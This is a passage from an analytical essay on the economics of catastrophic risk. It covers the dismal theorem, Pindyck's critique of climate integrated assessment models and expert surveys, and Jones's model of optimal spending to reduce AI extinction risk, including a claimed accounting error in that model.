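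Sherwood and colleagues describe the change from earlier assessments mainly as a rise in the low end of the range, which does not help rule out disaster. But they also found strong evidence from ancient climates against values above 4.5°C. In Roe and Baker's formula, the Sherwood range corresponds to an f between 0.54 and 0.69, or a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 0.13. If f follows a bell curve, the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C is about 0.4 percent, compared with 8.5 percent in Roe and Baker's illustration.

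Pindyck's criticism about climate sensitivity has therefore weakened considerably since 2013, but his criticism about damage has not weakened as much. A catastrophe could also come from moderate warming that does unexpectedly severe harm.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman gave the most extreme argument for worrying about unlikely outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. He showed that under certain assumptions this amount is unlimited, a result he called the "dismal theorem."

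Weitzman's dismal theorem requires a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as losses grow more extreme. In his derivation, the tail is fat because limited data leave us unsure how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extremes more probable. The theorem also assumes that consumption can get arbitrarily close to zero, and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The standard utility functions in integrated assessment models (IAMs) have this second property.

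At γ = 2, for example, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, its contribution to the dollar's expected value shrinks and the total is finite. But if the probability of n halvings is proportional to 1/n³, the contributions are proportional to 4ⁿ/n³, which is 4 for one halving, 2 for two, 4 again for four and over 1,000 for ten. The total is then infinite, and nearly all of it comes from futures that almost certainly will not occur.

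Weitzman put a floor under consumption, related to the value of a life, and proved that willingness to pay rises without limit as the floor approaches zero. He did not conclude from this that society should spend everything it has on the climate. Any recommendation depends on where the floor is, which cannot be determined from data.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would have to regard even a tiny chance of near-zero consumption as unboundedly bad, yet they accept small risks of death every day. He also saw no evidence so far that the tail dominates climate policy as the theorem describes.

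Pindyck rejects the theorem too. He notes that a fat tail does not by itself make abatement very valuable, and cites his *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), where he argued that the value of an extra dollar must have some upper limit. With any such limit, that dollar's expected value is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more abatement than a fat-tailed one.

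Limiting how valuable an extra dollar can become makes the answer finite but leaves it very uncertain. In the halving example, suppose the chance of at least one halving is 1 percent, consumption otherwise stays the same, and nobody discounts the future. If an extra dollar stops gaining value after five halvings, when people have 3 percent of today's consumption, a dollar guaranteed to arrive in the future is worth $1.30 today. If it stops after ten, that dollar is worth $54. So Pindyck and Nordhaus are right that the theorem does not prove that society should spend without limit, but Weitzman's underlying worry remains, because the result still depends on how one values conditions nobody has experienced.

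### Pindyck's objection to simulation

Many modelers handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, run the model thousands of times with random draws, and report the average and the spread. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing, because the modeler has to invent the distributions too.

To test how much the choice of distribution matters, Pindyck took three plausible distributions for future warming, including Roe and Baker's, and gave them the same mean and variance. They still implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. A modeler could therefore change the answer by choosing a different shape, even if scientists agreed on the mean and variance.

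Suppose one distribution gives equal odds of 2°C and 4°C of warming, while another gives a 16-in-17 chance of 2.75°C and a 1-in-17 chance of 7°C. Both have a mean of 3°C and a variance of 1. With DICE's quadratic damage curve and γ = 2, they produce exactly the same expected harm. With a fourth-power curve, the distribution that includes 7°C produces 43 percent more. The shape of the distribution matters much more if damage rises steeply, so uncertainty about the probabilities and uncertainty about the equations compound each other.

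Pindyck considers the equations the deeper problem. No number of random draws from the parameters of one damage function will show that a different function is correct. The Working Group's 150,000 runs, for example, showed how much uncertainty about climate sensitivity matters within three models, but they left out most of the uncertainty about damage.

Pindyck goes too far in saying that such simulations teach nothing, because they can show which inputs matter and whether a conclusion holds across every value that anyone seriously defends. But the spread of the results reflects only the uncertainty the modeler chose to include, and readers easily mistake it for a measure of how much is unknown.

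### Planning under uncertainty

Ordinary Monte Carlo simulations also leave out decisions under uncertainty, because everything about the future is known within each run. Stochastic models correct this by computing the best policy for a government that does not know what will happen and adjusts as it finds out.

Yongyang Cai and Thomas Lontzek built such a version of DICE with Kenneth Judd. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2019), Cai and Lontzek found that both kinds of risk change the SCC substantially, and that the SCC should vary unpredictably over time. Earlier, with the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, they had added five tipping points, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, that could trigger one another, which raised the SCC from $15 to $116 a ton.

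Simon Dietz and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021). They combined published models of eight tipping points and found that together the tipping points raised the SCC by about 25 percent, with a 10 percent chance of more than doubling it.

These models address the complaint that IAMs leave out catastrophes. They also show that ignoring the risk biases the SCC downward, which a modeler can learn without knowing the exact probabilities. But the SCC rises by nearly 700 percent in one study and 25 percent in the other. Pindyck would expect this kind of disagreement, because both teams had to assume how much economic harm a tipping point does.

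### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck builds formal models of catastrophe himself. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), he and Ian Martin of the London School of Economics asked which disasters society should prevent when it faces several, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and extreme climate change. In their model, disasters strike at random with a given average frequency, and each reduces consumption.

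Let w be the share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert one disaster, considered alone, and τ the share that averting it costs. An ordinary cost-benefit test recommends action whenever w is larger than τ. Martin and Pindyck proved that this can go wrong. At γ = 2, society should instead choose the set of disasters that maximizes

[1 + Σ w/(1 − w)] × Π(1 − τ),

where the sum and the product run over the disasters it averts.

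Suppose society would give up 20 percent of consumption to avert any one of three disasters (w), and averting each would cost 18 percent (τ). Averting one is as good as raising consumption by 2.5 percent (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025). Averting two is as good as raising it by only 0.9 percent, and averting all three is as bad as losing 3.5 percent, even though each project is worth doing on its own. The gain shrinks because each project leaves people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more.

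Martin and Pindyck added deaths in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), using the value people place on their own lives to convert a death into an equivalent loss of wealth. They found that society should be willing to give up 10 percent or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics.

Pindyck therefore doesn't object to equations themselves. *Averting Catastrophes* establishes a rule that holds for many possible probabilities, and a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting any particular number. The 10 percent figure is closer to what he criticizes because it depends on assumed frequencies and death rates, but past pandemics provide some evidence for both, whereas there is no such record for AI extinction.

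### Extinction as a single number

Growth-versus-extinction models avoid the dismal theorem by treating extinction as a finite loss. In Jones's models, the dead have a utility of zero, so the loss from extinction equals the welfare that people would otherwise have had. No outcome in these models can be worse, and the tail of the distribution reduces to one number, the probability of extinction.

The AI models are simpler than IAMs partly because they leave out outcomes short of extinction, in which AI might leave survivors much poorer or without control of their future. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes a similar point in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides dated 2023, evidently a misprint for 2025), where he lists mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power among AI's possible harms.

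Jones's utility function cannot easily include outcomes that leave survivors very poor. At γ = 2 it is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than one-seventh of the American average. This implies that such people would be better off dead, yet many people live on less than that today. A model that included very poor survivors would need a different function, and the questions about the tail would then arise again.

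For a single gamble on extinction, only the average probability matters. Expected welfare is (1 − p) × U, so a planner who thinks p is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent gets the same result as one who is sure it is 10 percent. Pindyck's demonstration with equal means and variances therefore does not apply here, and wide disagreement among experts is not a problem if someone can justify an average.

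### When the danger repeats every year

Uncertainty does matter if the danger recurs, as in Jones's first model. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, the chance of survival is 96 percent in the safer case and 47 percent in the more dangerous one. The average chance of survival rises to 71 percent, even though the average hazard is still 1 percent.

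The gap widens with time. Over 100 years, the chance of survival is 53 percent with the uncertain hazard and 37 percent with the certain one. People survive mostly in worlds where the hazard was low all along. After 40 years without a catastrophe, the chance that the hazard is 1.9 percent falls from 50 to 33 percent, and the expected hazard falls from 1 to 0.69 percent. Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates uses the same mathematics.

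The effect can be very large for Jones's planner. The table uses his equations with 10 percent growth and a value of life of 6.

| How the planner treats the hazard | Best length of AI use, γ = 1 | Best length of AI use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for certain | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1% or 1.9%, equally likely | 940 years | 4.9 years |
| Average of the best plans for 0.1% and 1.9% | 470 years | 13 years |
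| Worst case, 1.9% | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, uncertainty raises the optimal length of use from 40 to 940 years and the accepted chance of extinction from 33 to 80 percent. Because this utility has no upper bound, the possibility of a low hazard is so attractive that the planner in effect bets on it. At γ = 2, the same uncertainty adds less than half a year of use.

Pindyck treats ignorance as a reason to buy more insurance in climate policy, but in Jones's first model, ignorance about the hazard leads the planner to take more risk. That result is not reassuring, because it assumes a planner who cares only about expected utility and commits to a plan in advance. For people who distrust their own probabilities, Lashkari suggests choosing the plan that does best under the worst plausible hazard, which would mean never using the AI.

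The third row shows the result of finding the best plan for each possible hazard and then averaging the plans, which is how Jones summarizes his simulations of safety spending. The average is 470 years or 13 years, and neither is the best choice for someone who does not know the hazard.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given. Society has income y and spends x of it on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. People choose x to maximize

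u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it, because the danger comes at the end of a period of several years. They should spend until the last dollar's worth of consumption given up equals the value of the safety it buys, or u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)].

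With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of that risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Since α means little to most readers, Jones expresses it as the share of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending a year's GDP.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
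| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones sets γ at 2 and gives future generations no weight. His motivation is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. That amount spread over 10 to 20 years is 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

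In the model's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time moves this to between 5.9 percent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. Jones then runs 10 million simulations, drawing each input in the table uniformly from its range. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent.

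The results appear to contain an accounting mistake, although the conclusion looks robust on this evidence and a critic could not dismiss it by disputing one input alone.

### What the spending buys

In Jones's baseline, the recommended program takes 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, about 1.6 years' GDP in total, and lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the rest of a life, by the time the danger arrives, at about 120 years' consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.33 percent of that, or 0.4 years' GDP. The program therefore costs about four times as much as it gains.

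The units in Jones's calculation are inconsistent, because it counts ten years of effect from the spending but only one year of lost consumption. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

One year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Jones assumes that spending all of it would eliminate half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than the $85,000 it would cost.

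Charging for all ten years changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten. The next table keeps the other baseline inputs the same. Its first three reported figures come from Jones, and the rest are calculated from his equations.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's accounting | Best yearly spending, full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
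| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Some spending would be worthwhile in roughly 15 percent of the simulations with a risk of up to 2 percent, instead of 67 percent, and in about half of those with a risk of up to 10 percent.

Neither Lashkari nor Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist who also commented on the paper, raises the problem. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 use the same approximation and baseline. In the abstract of the published version, Jones still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

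### Whether the objection defeats Jones

Pindyck's complaint about the shape of distributions does little to weaken Jones's model. Expected welfare is linear in both the extinction risk and the removable share, so if these are independent of each other and of the other inputs, only their averages matter to someone who has to choose one level of spending. The best choice would then be the same whether the extinction risk is spread evenly between 0 and 2 percent or concentrated near 1 percent.

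Pindyck's objection holds for the average risk. Jones set that average at 1 percent, which he calls conservative, by drawing the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent. The survey of AI researchers he cites has median answers of 5 or 10 percent. Once the full cost is included, 1 percent and 5 percent lead to opposite recommendations, and ten million draws from a range Jones chose cannot determine which is right.

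Pindyck's critique also applies to the equation for δ(x), which assumes that spending can never make AI more dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) worries that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm, and points out that many people working on AI risk already accuse each other of increasing it. None of Jones's simulations includes that possibility. If there were a one-in-three chance that spending raised the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the average removable share would fall from 50 percent to 17 percent.

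Other work supports higher spending but does not establish how effective that spending would be. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, even someone who considers the risk very low, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does, should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. That is again the price of eliminating the risk completely. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future.

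Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, writes that Jones's main conclusion seems "incontrovertible" but doubts that governments would act on it. She compares AI with asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States spent up to $3 billion to reduce the chance of a devastating impact over ten years by about 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes from Jones. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, so indifference does not explain the gap. Chevalier suggests that people may value extinction differently from individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the spending to others, and with AI they could profit by developing it faster while others hold back.

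Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones will not give an exact figure and says only that it is far above current spending. A much simpler calculation can test that weaker claim. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million, even ignoring the rest of the world. On Jones's baseline curve, the first billion lowers it by only 1.2 in 10 million. But on that curve the first billion is barely more productive per dollar than the next trillion, although the most promising research would normally be funded first. If the first billion is at least three times as effective as the curve implies, it is worth spending at an extinction risk of 1 percent.

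## Pindyck's alternative: asking experts about outcomes

Pindyck thinks economists should treat a climate catastrophe the way analysts treated nuclear war during the Cold War. Nobody had data or a reliable model to calculate the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but analysts still had to judge what arms control was worth. They imagined plausible ways for a war to start and roughly estimated how likely and how damaging each would be.

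The comparison accurately describes what people do when they have no model. It doesn't show that the resulting estimates are reliable, because there has been no nuclear war against which to check the analysts' odds.

Pindyck proposed asking experts about the economic outcomes of climate change without asking what would cause them. A 20 percent fall in GDP does the same harm whether it comes from extreme warming with moderate effects or from moderate warming with extreme effects. An expert can therefore give a probability for the loss without committing to a climate sensitivity or a damage function. The experts also estimate how far emissions would have to fall to rule the loss out. The present value of avoiding the loss, B, divided by the total emission cuts, ΔE, gives the average social cost of carbon (average SCC).

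Defenders of IAMs object that experts must have some model in their heads, and that it would be better to write it down. Pindyck answers that the equations in an IAM already express one expert's opinion, the modeler's, and that a survey collects many.

### One hypothetical expert

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) works through the calculation for an imaginary expert. The expert gives these probabilities for the state of the world economy in 50 years if governments take no further action.

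| Loss of GDP from climate change | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 5.1 percent. The two worst outcomes have a combined probability of only 9 percent but contribute 3 of the 5.1 percentage points. If emission cuts made both impossible, and the other probabilities were scaled up to total 100 percent, the expected loss would fall to 2.3 percent. The cuts would therefore save 2.8 percent of GDP in year 50.

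Climate damage will not arrive all at once in year 50, so the calculation needs a path. Pindyck assumes that the loss in year t is

z_t = z_m (1 − e^(−βt)),

where z_m is the eventual maximum and β sets how quickly the loss approaches it. Comparing the losses an expert expects in 50 years and at a much later date gives β, which is about 0.01 here. The loss in year 50 is then 39 percent of the maximum, and the saving of 2.8 percent of GDP eventually grows to about 7 percent.

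With a discount rate R and economic growth g, the present value of the savings is

B = βY₀ × (expected loss with the tail − expected loss without it) / [(R − g)(R + β − g)(1 − e^(−50β))],

where Y₀ is current GDP. At R = 4 percent and g = 2 percent, B comes to 1.18 times current GDP.

The expert also thinks that emissions will grow by 2 percent a year under business as usual, and that they would have to shrink by 2 percent a year to rule out the two worst outcomes. If m₀ and m₁ are these two growth rates and E₀ is current yearly emissions, the total cut is

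ΔE = (m₀ − m₁)E₀ / [(R − m₀)(R − m₁)],

or 33.3 times current emissions. This formula discounts tons as if they were dollars, which looks odd. Pindyck's reason is that if cutting a ton always costs the same, a cut made later costs less in present value, and he wants to compare benefits and cuts on the same footing.

In 2013, world GDP was about $75 trillion and emissions were about 33 billion tons. B is therefore $89 trillion and ΔE is 1.1 trillion tons, which gives an average SCC of $81 a ton.

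The $81 is an average for the whole program, so the cuts are worth making if they cost less than $81 a ton on average. The usual SCC instead measures the damage from one more ton, which is what economists want for setting today's carbon tax. Pindyck chose the average because no expert could say what a single ton will do over the next century. He also sees a political advantage, since governments that struggle to agree on any climate policy are unlikely to agree on a price that changes every year.

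Pindyck uses the same imaginary expert to show how much the SCC depends on the chance of extreme losses. If emissions had to shrink by 5 percent a year to prevent all climate damage, the average SCC would be $124. If losses of 20 percent or more were impossible from the start, it would be $55.

Even so, the formula leaves out part of Pindyck's argument for insurance, because it counts a dollar lost in a ruined economy the same as a dollar lost in a rich one. Weighting the losses with γ = 2 would raise the benefit in year 50 by 80 percent.

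### Why the discount rate matters less, and when it doesn't

A higher discount rate lowers the present value of future benefits. The usual SCC divides those benefits by one ton emitted now, which the rate doesn't affect. The average SCC divides them by future emission cuts, which are also discounted, so Pindyck expects it to change much less with the rate. The first four columns of the table come from his example. The last column uses his formula but assumes that emissions would stay constant under business as usual and would have to fall by 4 percent a year.

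| Discount rate | B, trillion dollars | ΔE, trillion tons | Average SCC | Average SCC with constant business-as-usual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 712 | 5.87 | $121 | $870 |
| 3% | 267 | 2.64 | $101 | $420 |
| 4% | 89 | 1.10 | $81 | $215 |
| 6% | 26.7 | 0.41 | $65 | $120 |

Between the first row and the last, the benefits fall by a factor of 27, but Pindyck's average SCC falls by less than half. Much of this stability comes from a coincidence in his example, where emissions and GDP both grow by 2 percent. R − m₀ in one formula therefore equals R − g in the other, and the two cancel. These are the terms most sensitive to R when R is close to g.

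With constant emissions they no longer cancel, and the average SCC varies sevenfold over the same range of discount rates. It rises almost sixfold as the rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, nearly as much as the Interagency Working Group's SCC did. So the average SCC is less sensitive to the discount rate only if emissions would otherwise grow as fast as the economy.

### The 2016 survey

Pindyck tried the method on real experts in the spring of 2016. He searched a database of academic publications for work on climate change from the previous ten years, kept the most cited tenth in each of five fields, and emailed 6,833 of the authors. About 1,000 replied, but roughly 400 of them left out essential answers or gave answers that made no sense. The remaining 600 or so were about 9 percent of those he contacted. He then removed outliers, which left 534.

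The questionnaire took about ten minutes. It asked for the probability that climate change would lower world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and for the most likely loss in 2066 and 2150. It then asked how fast emissions would grow under business as usual, what emissions growth rate would bring the chance of a loss of 20 percent or more close to zero, and what discount rate to use. Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

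Pindyck first calculated an average SCC for each respondent whose answers were complete enough, using a discount rate of 3 percent and business-as-usual emissions growth of 2.3 percent for all of them.

| Respondents | Number | Mean average SCC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 386 | $291 |
| Economists | 113 | $174 |
| Climate scientists | 220 | $316 |

All three means are several times the US government's SCC at the time, which was about $40. The individual results vary widely around the mean of $291. About a third are below $100, many are between $100 and $700, and a few exceed $1,000. This spread comes mostly from different beliefs about damage. Estimates of the most likely loss in 2066, for example, ranged from 2 to 30 percent of GDP. Discounting adds nothing to the spread, because every result uses the same discount rate.

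He also fitted probability curves to everyone's answers combined. These curves imply a 26 percent chance that climate change will lower GDP by 20 percent or more within 50 years. For comparison, US output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression. The average SCC for the whole group is $209, $278 or $295, depending on the curve, and the fat-tailed curve gives the highest figure.

For economists alone, the thin-tailed curve gives $149 and the fat-tailed one $348, although both fit the answers about equally well. Pindyck's complaint about arbitrary distributions in Monte Carlo simulations therefore also applies to his own method. The survey asked about five sizes of loss, so someone still has to choose a curve that fits the answers and extends beyond them.

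### Do confident experts expect less damage?

Among respondents who rated their confidence in the probabilities at 3 or higher, the average SCC was much lower, between $108 and $138. Removing more outliers lowered it further, to $80–$100 according to the abstract but $67–$86 in the detailed results. Pindyck suggests that someone who trusts economists and confident respondents, and removes outliers, should use about $80.

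Pindyck attributes the lower figure to confident respondents usually giving lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. His published averages suggest a different cause. The benefit of eliminating those outcomes, calculated backward from those averages, is about 8 percent of GDP in 2066 for the confident group and 7 percent for all respondents.

The difference comes from the denominator. For the group figures, Pindyck used each group's own average discount rate and emissions growth. The confident group expects emissions to grow by 2.46 percent a year and discounts at 2.61 percent, so the present value of a year's business-as-usual emissions shrinks by only 0.15 percent a year. The required cuts, added up over all future years, come to about 650 times current emissions, compared with about 150 times for all respondents. The benefits also rise, but by much less, so the ratio falls by half.

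The next table shows the group figures recalculated with the thin-tailed curve, using the discount rate and emissions growth that Pindyck applied to individuals. The results are approximate because he rounded the published averages.

| Respondents | Pindyck's group figure | With the same 3% discount rate and 2.3% emissions growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | $209 | $220 |
| Confident | $108 | $240 |
| All, more outliers removed | $147 | $170 |
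| Confident, more outliers removed | $67 | $220 |

Compared on equal terms, the confident respondents imply about the same price as the others or a higher one. The case for $80 therefore depends mostly on a difference of a fraction of a percentage point between two averages. The use of group averages also explains most of the regional difference with this curve, which gives $341 for Europeans and $207 for North Americans, even though the individual results average about $284 in both regions. Europeans chose an average discount rate of 2.6 percent and North Americans 2.94 percent, and the lower rate raises the benefits by more than it raises the required cuts.

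Small changes in expected emissions growth have a similar effect on the full sample. If respondents had said 2 percent on average instead of 2.34 percent, the group figure would have been about $360 instead of $209. Nobody can forecast emissions growth over 50 years to within a third of a percentage point, and the formula extends the forecast forever.

### Who answered, and what they knew

A usable response rate of 9 percent makes it hard to know whom the survey represents. Pindyck hoped the best-informed experts would be the ones to reply, but admits that people with the strongest views may have replied instead, and that some may have exaggerated to encourage stricter policy. He had promised confidentiality and kept no identifying information, so he could not compare those who replied with those who didn't.

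Most respondents also had to answer questions outside their own field. A climate scientist may know a lot about warming but little about how it affects GDP, or may never have thought about a discount rate. An economist may understand both and still be unable to judge which emissions path would prevent a 20 percent loss. Leaving out the causes of a catastrophe doesn't make it easier to estimate, because an expert who takes the question seriously has to work through the same chain from emissions to damage.

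Some experts presumably took their numbers from IAMs. Pindyck accepts this, since he wants to summarize current opinion however people arrived at it. But experts who have all read the same damage estimates do not give fully independent judgments, and averaging their answers cannot remove an error they share.

The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction stated that emissions growth under business as usual "might fall to about 2%", and the average answer was 2.3 percent. Pindyck reports that respondents largely agreed on this number, as would be expected if they had read the introduction. The questionnaire also mentioned that some economists would consider a loss of more than 20 percent catastrophic, and compared the losses with the Great Depression and with Japan at the end of the Second World War.

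Pindyck discusses several other problems at length:

- Random error can raise the average probability of disaster. Someone who really believes in a 2 percent chance can overstate it by 20 points but cannot understate it by more than 2.
- Respondents may have disagreed about what GDP includes. He asked them to count illness, social unrest and ruined ecosystems as lost GDP, and those who ignored the instruction would have given probabilities that were too low.
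- "Near zero" could mean a probability of several percent or one indistinguishable from nothing. Some respondents may have doubted that any cut in emissions would achieve it.
- Anyone who forgot that governments already had climate policies would have expected too much damage under business as usual.

Pindyck can't say which way these errors push the overall result. Interviews would have caught some of them, because an interviewer can explain a question and ask why an answer seems inconsistent. But he didn't have the money for interviews, and the confidentiality rules didn't permit them. He warns readers not to treat his survey as a substitute for proper expert elicitation.

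Some respondents were confused by the survey and gave a higher probability for a loss of at least 20 percent than for a loss of at least 10 percent, which is impossible. If their numbers added up to less than one, Pindyck assumed they had misread the question and given a separate probability for each size of loss, and he converted their answers. Otherwise he dropped their answers.

In 2015, Pindyck expected experts to find it "relatively easy" to reach a consensus on these questions, or at least on a range of answers. After the survey, he wrote that he could not offer a specific SCC or even a narrow range. He takes the disagreement as evidence of how little anyone knows, which casts further doubt on IAMs that assume such knowledge. This is a reasonable criticism of IAMs, but it leaves governments with about as wide a choice of carbon prices as before.

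The survey is more useful as evidence about expert opinion. Respondents who give a one-in-four chance of losing a fifth of world output do not share DICE's assumption that even 5°C of warming would cost much less than that. A reader can also see where each number comes from and redo the arithmetic when something looks wrong, which would take far more work with a large IAM.

### Using expert opinion inside a model

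Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of New York University agree with Pindyck that IAMs depend too much on the opinions of the few people who built them, but they would keep the models. Climate scientists have data to calibrate the step from emissions to warming, and an economist without a model would have to estimate the effect of a single ton of emissions by intuition. In *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (2016), Howard and Sylvan therefore asked experts about the discount rate and climate damage and put the answers into DICE.

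The survey went to 1,103 people who had published on climate change in leading economics journals since 1994. A third of them, 365, completed it. Respondents expected warming of 3°C by 2090 to reduce GDP by a mean of 10.2 percent and a median of 5.5 percent. In a survey of 19 experts that Nordhaus published in 1994, the corresponding figures were 3.6 and 1.9 percent.

Fitting DICE's quadratic damage curve to the new average gives a coefficient of 0.102/3², or 0.0113. This raises the model's SCC for 2015 from $23 to $113 a ton. Also using the 2 to 3 percent discount rate that respondents typically recommended raises the SCC to roughly ten times the original $23.

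The result depends heavily on how one combines the answers. The mean damage estimate is nearly twice the median because a minority of respondents expected enormous losses, and using the median would lower the $113 by about half. The gap is even wider for the chance that 3°C of warming would permanently reduce world income by at least a quarter, where the mean answer was 22 percent and the median was 10 percent. Neither the mean nor the median is obviously correct, and a government could choose whichever gives the carbon price it prefers.

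Many respondents also gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, a person who thinks the most likely loss is 30 percent cannot also think there is only a 10 percent chance of losing 25 percent or more. When Howard and Sylvan fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, they had to discard about a quarter of the responses for inconsistencies of this kind. The respondents were economists who had published on the subject, so knowing the field evidently does not guarantee coherent probabilities.

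The survey also doesn't solve the problem of extreme warming. Respondents were asked about damage at 3°C, and Howard and Sylvan kept DICE's quadratic curve. On that curve, the average answer implies that the world loses all its output at about 9°C, but no respondent was asked about 9°C. Howard and Sylvan ran into this problem when they tried to include catastrophes. Some of the distributions they fitted gave such high probabilities of near-total ruin that DICE stopped producing sensible solutions, so they excluded them. With one of the distributions they kept, the SCC rose from $113 to $197.

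Their method improves on letting one modeler choose the level of damage, and it keeps the physics-based part of the model. It also estimates the cost of an additional ton of emissions, which Pindyck's average SCC cannot do. But the experts estimate damage at only one temperature, so the modeler still has to choose the shape of the damage curve.

### Giving better judges more weight

Neither survey tested whether the respondents were good at estimating probabilities. A research team at Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank, did test this when it needed forecasts of economic growth up to 2300. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) replaced the Interagency Working Group's five fixed scenarios with probability distributions, partly by interviewing ten economists about growth and ten specialists about emissions.

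The growth panel included Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu, both of whom later modeled the risks of AI. Each interview took about two hours. The economists first practiced on four questions and learned the answers, so that they could notice their own overconfidence. They then answered 11 calibration questions whose answers only the researchers knew. Finally, they forecast income per person for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

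For each calibration question, an expert gave a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The researchers scored two things:

1. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true values match the stated probabilities. About one in ten should fall outside the 90 percent ranges, and about half should lie above the medians. An expert whose ranges miss five of the 11 true values has done something that would happen to a well-calibrated person only about three times in a thousand, and scores close to zero.
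2. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. It stops people from earning a high score with ranges so wide that they say nothing.

The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight, as long as statistical accuracy is above a minimum. Experts maximize their expected score over many questions by stating their honest beliefs.

One of the ten economists declined the calibration questions. Of the other nine, six passed the accuracy threshold, and their weights ranged from 3 to 30 percent. The three who failed had no influence on the weighted forecast. Weighting all nine equally would also have produced an acceptably accurate forecast, but with much wider ranges.

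Rennert and colleagues set the threshold at the conventional 5 percent level because the result then hardly changed when they left out any one expert or any one question. The threshold that produced the best combined score would have given all the weight to a single economist.

Six passes out of nine is an unusually good result. In a review of 49 earlier studies that the researchers cite, three-quarters of 530 experts failed the same test. This is a problem for surveys without calibration questions, including Pindyck's, because most respondents probably state their uncertainty poorly. Asking them how confident they feel does not help much, because overconfident respondents would also report high confidence.

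The distant future remained just as uncertain after calibration. The weighted forecast gives a 1 percent chance that long-run growth in income per person will be below −0.6 percent a year and a 1 percent chance that it will be above 4.4 percent. Over 280 years, the lower rate would reduce income by about four-fifths and the higher rate would multiply it by about 170,000. For a model of the SCC, the forecast is still an improvement on five scenarios because it includes both possibilities and the panel's estimate of how likely they are.

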